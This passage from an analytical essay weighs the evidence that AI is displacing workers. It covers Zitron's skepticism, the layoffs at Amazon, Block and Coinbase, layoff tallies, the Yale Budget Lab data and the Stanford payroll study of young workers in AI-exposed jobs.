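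But AI can eliminate jobs without doing anyone's whole job. Suppose 100 engineers each make ten code changes a week and spend four hours on each. If AI makes 12% of the changes by itself and halves the time for the rest, the same 1,000 changes take 1,760 hours, which is a week's work for 44 engineers. The company could keep all 100 engineers and make more than twice as many changes, or dismiss 56 of them.

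## Layoffs attributed to AI in 2025 and 2026, and what the data show

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A few weeks later Zitron, in *Sincerity Wins The War*, objected that Amodei had given no data and was trying to alarm journalists. He criticized Business Insider, Fortune and Mashable for repeating the figure, and praised Allison Morrow of CNN for pointing out that Amodei was a salesman who had cited no research.

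The objection is fair, but a forecast without evidence can still come true, and this one runs until 2030. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. His argument is more believable because it is in tension with his chief executive's warnings, although a company selling AI to employers also gains if the public stops worrying about jobs.

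### The entry-level jobs scare

Zitron also attacked a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics that described signs that AI was displacing entry-level workers. Axios had called it "hard evidence". According to Zitron, the report's entire case was that information companies had adopted AI and that employment in some roles had fallen since 2022. He was right that this was weak evidence, because rising interest rates that year and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic could also have caused the decline. The report would at least have needed to compare young workers in jobs that AI could affect with those in other jobs.

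Zitron's harshest criticism was for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. One technology executive had told Roose that his company no longer hired engineers below a level that usually requires three to seven years' experience. Another said a single data scientist now did work that had needed 75 people at his previous company. Roose admitted that such anecdotes don't amount to mass joblessness, and Zitron mocked him for continuing the argument anyway. But Roose also worried that companies were turning to AI before it could handle entry-level work. Zitron gives a very similar explanation of how people lose jobs to software that can't replace them.

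Zitron conceded that AI was taking some jobs, but saw little or no research suggesting that it was doing so at scale. He thought nobody had proved that AI, "and not, say, outsourcing", was taking junior programmers' jobs.

Zitron asked reporters to find a company that had laid off, say, ten people and could show what the AI now did in their place, how much of their work it did and how well. Then he asked for ten such companies. He excluded freelancers who had lost work. He mentioned Klarna only as a company that had recently had to hire people back, although it probably comes closer than any other well-known company to meeting his demand.

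These are good questions to ask about a layoff. They are less useful for finding out whether AI reduces employment, because they don't cover companies that stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone.

### Zitron in February 2026

In 2026 Zitron argued more about forecasts than about particular layoffs. On February 26 he published a newsletter called *On NVIDIA and Analyslop*, followed by a podcast monologue the next day. "Analyslop" is his word for long, authoritative-sounding writing that contains few facts. His example was the Citrini Research scenario, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes as an imaginary memo from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Critics of AI weren't alone in doubting the scenario, since the trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal.

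Citrini wrote that by late 2025 a competent developer using AI coding tools could copy the core of a mid-sized business software product in weeks, though not perfectly. Zitron called this "a complete and utter lie". He was probably wrong, as Sumner's rewrite of Bun suggested a few months later. Translating a program is easier than designing one, and business customers also pay for support and security, but Citrini claimed only that the core functions could be copied.

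Zitron had a better case against Citrini's image of one cluster of AI chips in North Dakota doing the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, because no cluster was doing that. He added that a real cluster there loses money even when customers rent all of it around the clock, which may matter to investors but doesn't affect how much work the chips do.

Block announced one of the year's most discussed layoffs on the day Zitron's newsletter came out. He didn't mention it in the monologue.

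### Amazon, Block and Coinbase

Amazon announced on October 28, 2025 that it was cutting 14,000 white-collar jobs. The next day, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Amazon had cited AI, as had JPMorgan and Walmart, which planned to slow hiring. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really AI-driven. His denial is consistent with CNBC's report on a later round of Amazon layoffs, a report Newport preferred to Quartz's.

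If Jassy was right, the layoffs were most likely an ordinary reorganization, since his account rules out both substitution and an anticipatory cut. Citing AI as the reason would then be mild AI-washing. Amazon was spending heavily on AI, so the layoffs could also have been a funding cut, but showing that would require evidence that the savings were meant for AI. Jassy may have wanted to reassure the remaining staff, but he also gave up an explanation that investors tend to like, which is a reason to believe him.

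Block cut about 4,000 people, or 40% of its workforce. Axios' *Mass layoffs* (2026) quotes a post in which Jack Dorsey wrote that the AI tools Block was "creating and using" were already enabling a new way of working in smaller, flatter teams. A commentator in Fortune (2026) observed that Block, unlike some other large employers, had not played down the link between AI and its layoffs.

For AI to explain the whole cut, 6,000 people would have to do the work of 10,000, or two-thirds more each. Programmers with good AI tools might manage that, but it is harder to believe that a payments company's entire staff could.

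A former employee, writing in beSpacific's *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren't What They Seem*, says some AI coding tools had become a "real game-changer" and suggests that an engineering-minded leader like Dorsey could easily conclude that AI would soon transform the rest of the company's work. The writer compares this to Dorsey's early bets on Bitcoin and on closing offices at the start of the pandemic. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey described an "existential dread" that his company might become irrelevant in the coming years. According to Tech Brew, he also preferred one large cut to a series of small ones, which he thought would hurt morale. But if a company makes a single cut based on everything it expects AI to do, it will dismiss many people before AI is doing their work.

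Dorsey conceded that Block had overhired. Constantz and Mason (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing*, also pointed to the company's declining share price, and the former employee recalled layoffs in 2024, in 2025 and earlier that February meant to repair the damage from executives' turf wars. The job cuts therefore seem to have had several causes. AI probably replaced some programming work, but Block made much of the cut in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, and overhiring had left it with people it could dismiss whether or not the AI worked.

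Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs in May 2026 and cited market conditions ahead of AI. Exchanges earn fees on trades, so their income falls when people lose interest in crypto. Coinbase had also laid off staff during the 2022 slump, before ChatGPT came out. The 2026 layoffs were most likely an ordinary cut in a bad market. AI may have made managers more willing to cut deeply, but calling the announcement AI-washing would be harsh, since Coinbase put the market first.

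None of the three is a clear case of AI replacing workers, which is roughly what Zitron would predict, but people who think AI is very powerful would predict it too. Fortune (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent AI optimist, called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs that he attributes to pandemic overhiring. He thinks every large company is overstaffed by at least 25%. That number is a guess, and as an investor in AI companies, he has a financial interest in the public blaming managers rather than software. Still, his view shows that companies can use AI as an excuse even if the technology is as good as its supporters believe.

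### What counts of layoffs record

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tallies the layoffs that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed almost 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, according to the firm's figures as reported in Jezebel's *Citing AI, Jack Dorsey Fired 40% of His Staff*. That is about one in 3,000 American jobs.

MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reported that employers blamed AI for about 50,000 of the more than 150,000 layoffs in October 2025. The 50,000 was probably the total for the year up to October, because otherwise employers would have blamed AI for only about 5,000 layoffs in the other eleven months combined.

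Even an accurate tally records only the reasons companies give for layoffs. Amazon's 14,000 job cuts equal a quarter of the 2025 total, and whether they belong in it depends on whether one accepts Axios's report or Jassy's denial. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, concludes that AI automation may explain some narrow layoffs, while others seem intended to free up cash for AI or undo pandemic hiring. The tally could include all of these as "AI" layoffs.

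The count can also be too low because it leaves out companies that play down AI, contractors who lose work, and vacancies that employers decide not to fill. According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that they saw AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

New York State asks employers to disclose which layoffs were due to AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts as random walker, counts these disclosures among the evidence that companies are AI-washing when they say AI has replaced software engineers. Employers have less freedom to exaggerate on a legal form than in a press release. But they may also fear the publicity of admitting to automation, so the form could undercount these layoffs. The form also can't record jobs that employers never advertised.

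### A stable labor market overall

Economists can use employment data to look for AI's effect on jobs without relying on companies' explanations for layoffs. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* examined the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each kind of job. The researchers explained for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was widespread. An occupation's AI exposure, an estimate of how many of its tasks AI could perform or speed up, had no visible relationship to employment or unemployment.

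The lab has kept updating the analysis. In June 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that the lab still found no major unemployment from AI, and that AI's effect was similar to that of the internet in its early years.

This is good evidence for Zitron's claim that AI isn't replacing people at scale, and so is the 2026 survey in which more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment. But both could miss a decline in hiring. Executives may not count a junior job they never advertised as an effect on employment, and an occupation can keep its share of the workforce while the number of young workers in it falls.

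Edwards, a labor economist, told Platformer that it is very hard to see technology adding or removing jobs as it happens, and hard to attribute job losses to it even afterwards, because firms take a while to adjust. So a quiet labor market in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

For much of 2025, the research on young workers also seemed to support Zitron's view. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, Thompson recalls that John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times had seen entry-level technology hiring recover, and that the economics writer Noah Smith thought the evidence was strongly against the claim that AI was eliminating graduates' jobs. Thompson considered the matter settled until August, when Stanford economists released a study of payroll records.

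The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It uses the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, and compares workers of the same age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each set of jobs started with 100 young workers, the exposed jobs would now have 89 and the others 110. The headline figure of 19% is the percentage by which 89 is lower than 110. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs were dismissed.

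Many people still quote an earlier figure of 13%, as Fortune (2026) does in its account of a Dallas Fed study. That figure came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% overall. If that group began with 20% of all workers, its share would have fallen to 19.6%. That change would be easy to miss in the Yale lab's data on the occupational mix, so the two studies are compatible.

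The Stanford study is the strongest labor-market evidence against Zitron because it addresses most of his other explanations. The gap it found remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so pandemic overhiring in tech can't fully explain it. The gap also mostly remains when they account for remote work and for outsourcing, which Zitron himself had suggested as a cause. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

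The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to assist their own work. The economists based this distinction on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, so it reflects actual use of AI as well as guesses about what AI might do.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen nevertheless say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Some differences between the groups predate ChatGPT, although by November 2022 the exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations. The estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how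 the economists set up the calculation.

Education is the most serious complication, because the gap shrinks when the economists account for it. Recent graduates were struggling in general. According to New York Fed figures cited by Fortune, their unemployment rate was 5.6 to 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.2% for all adults, and 42.5% of those with jobs were underemployed. Because graduates tend to do the jobs exposed to AI, harm from another cause would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be the reason graduates are struggling, in which case adjusting for education hides part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

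If AI did cause the gap, it may be doing the work that juniors used to do, or managers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do that work. The second explanation would fit Zitron's skepticism well. The gap has emerged mainly because firms hire fewer young people, and a manager can decide not to hire after seeing a good demonstration of AI.

But the gap has kept growing. If managers had simply been fooled, they should have noticed the unfinished work by now and started hiring again. Zitron could answer that senior staff are doing the extra work, since he already blames their heavier workloads for the loss of entry-level jobs. Base pay has hardly changed in the payroll records, which gives this explanation little support but doesn't rule it out, because salaried employees often work longer hours for the same pay.
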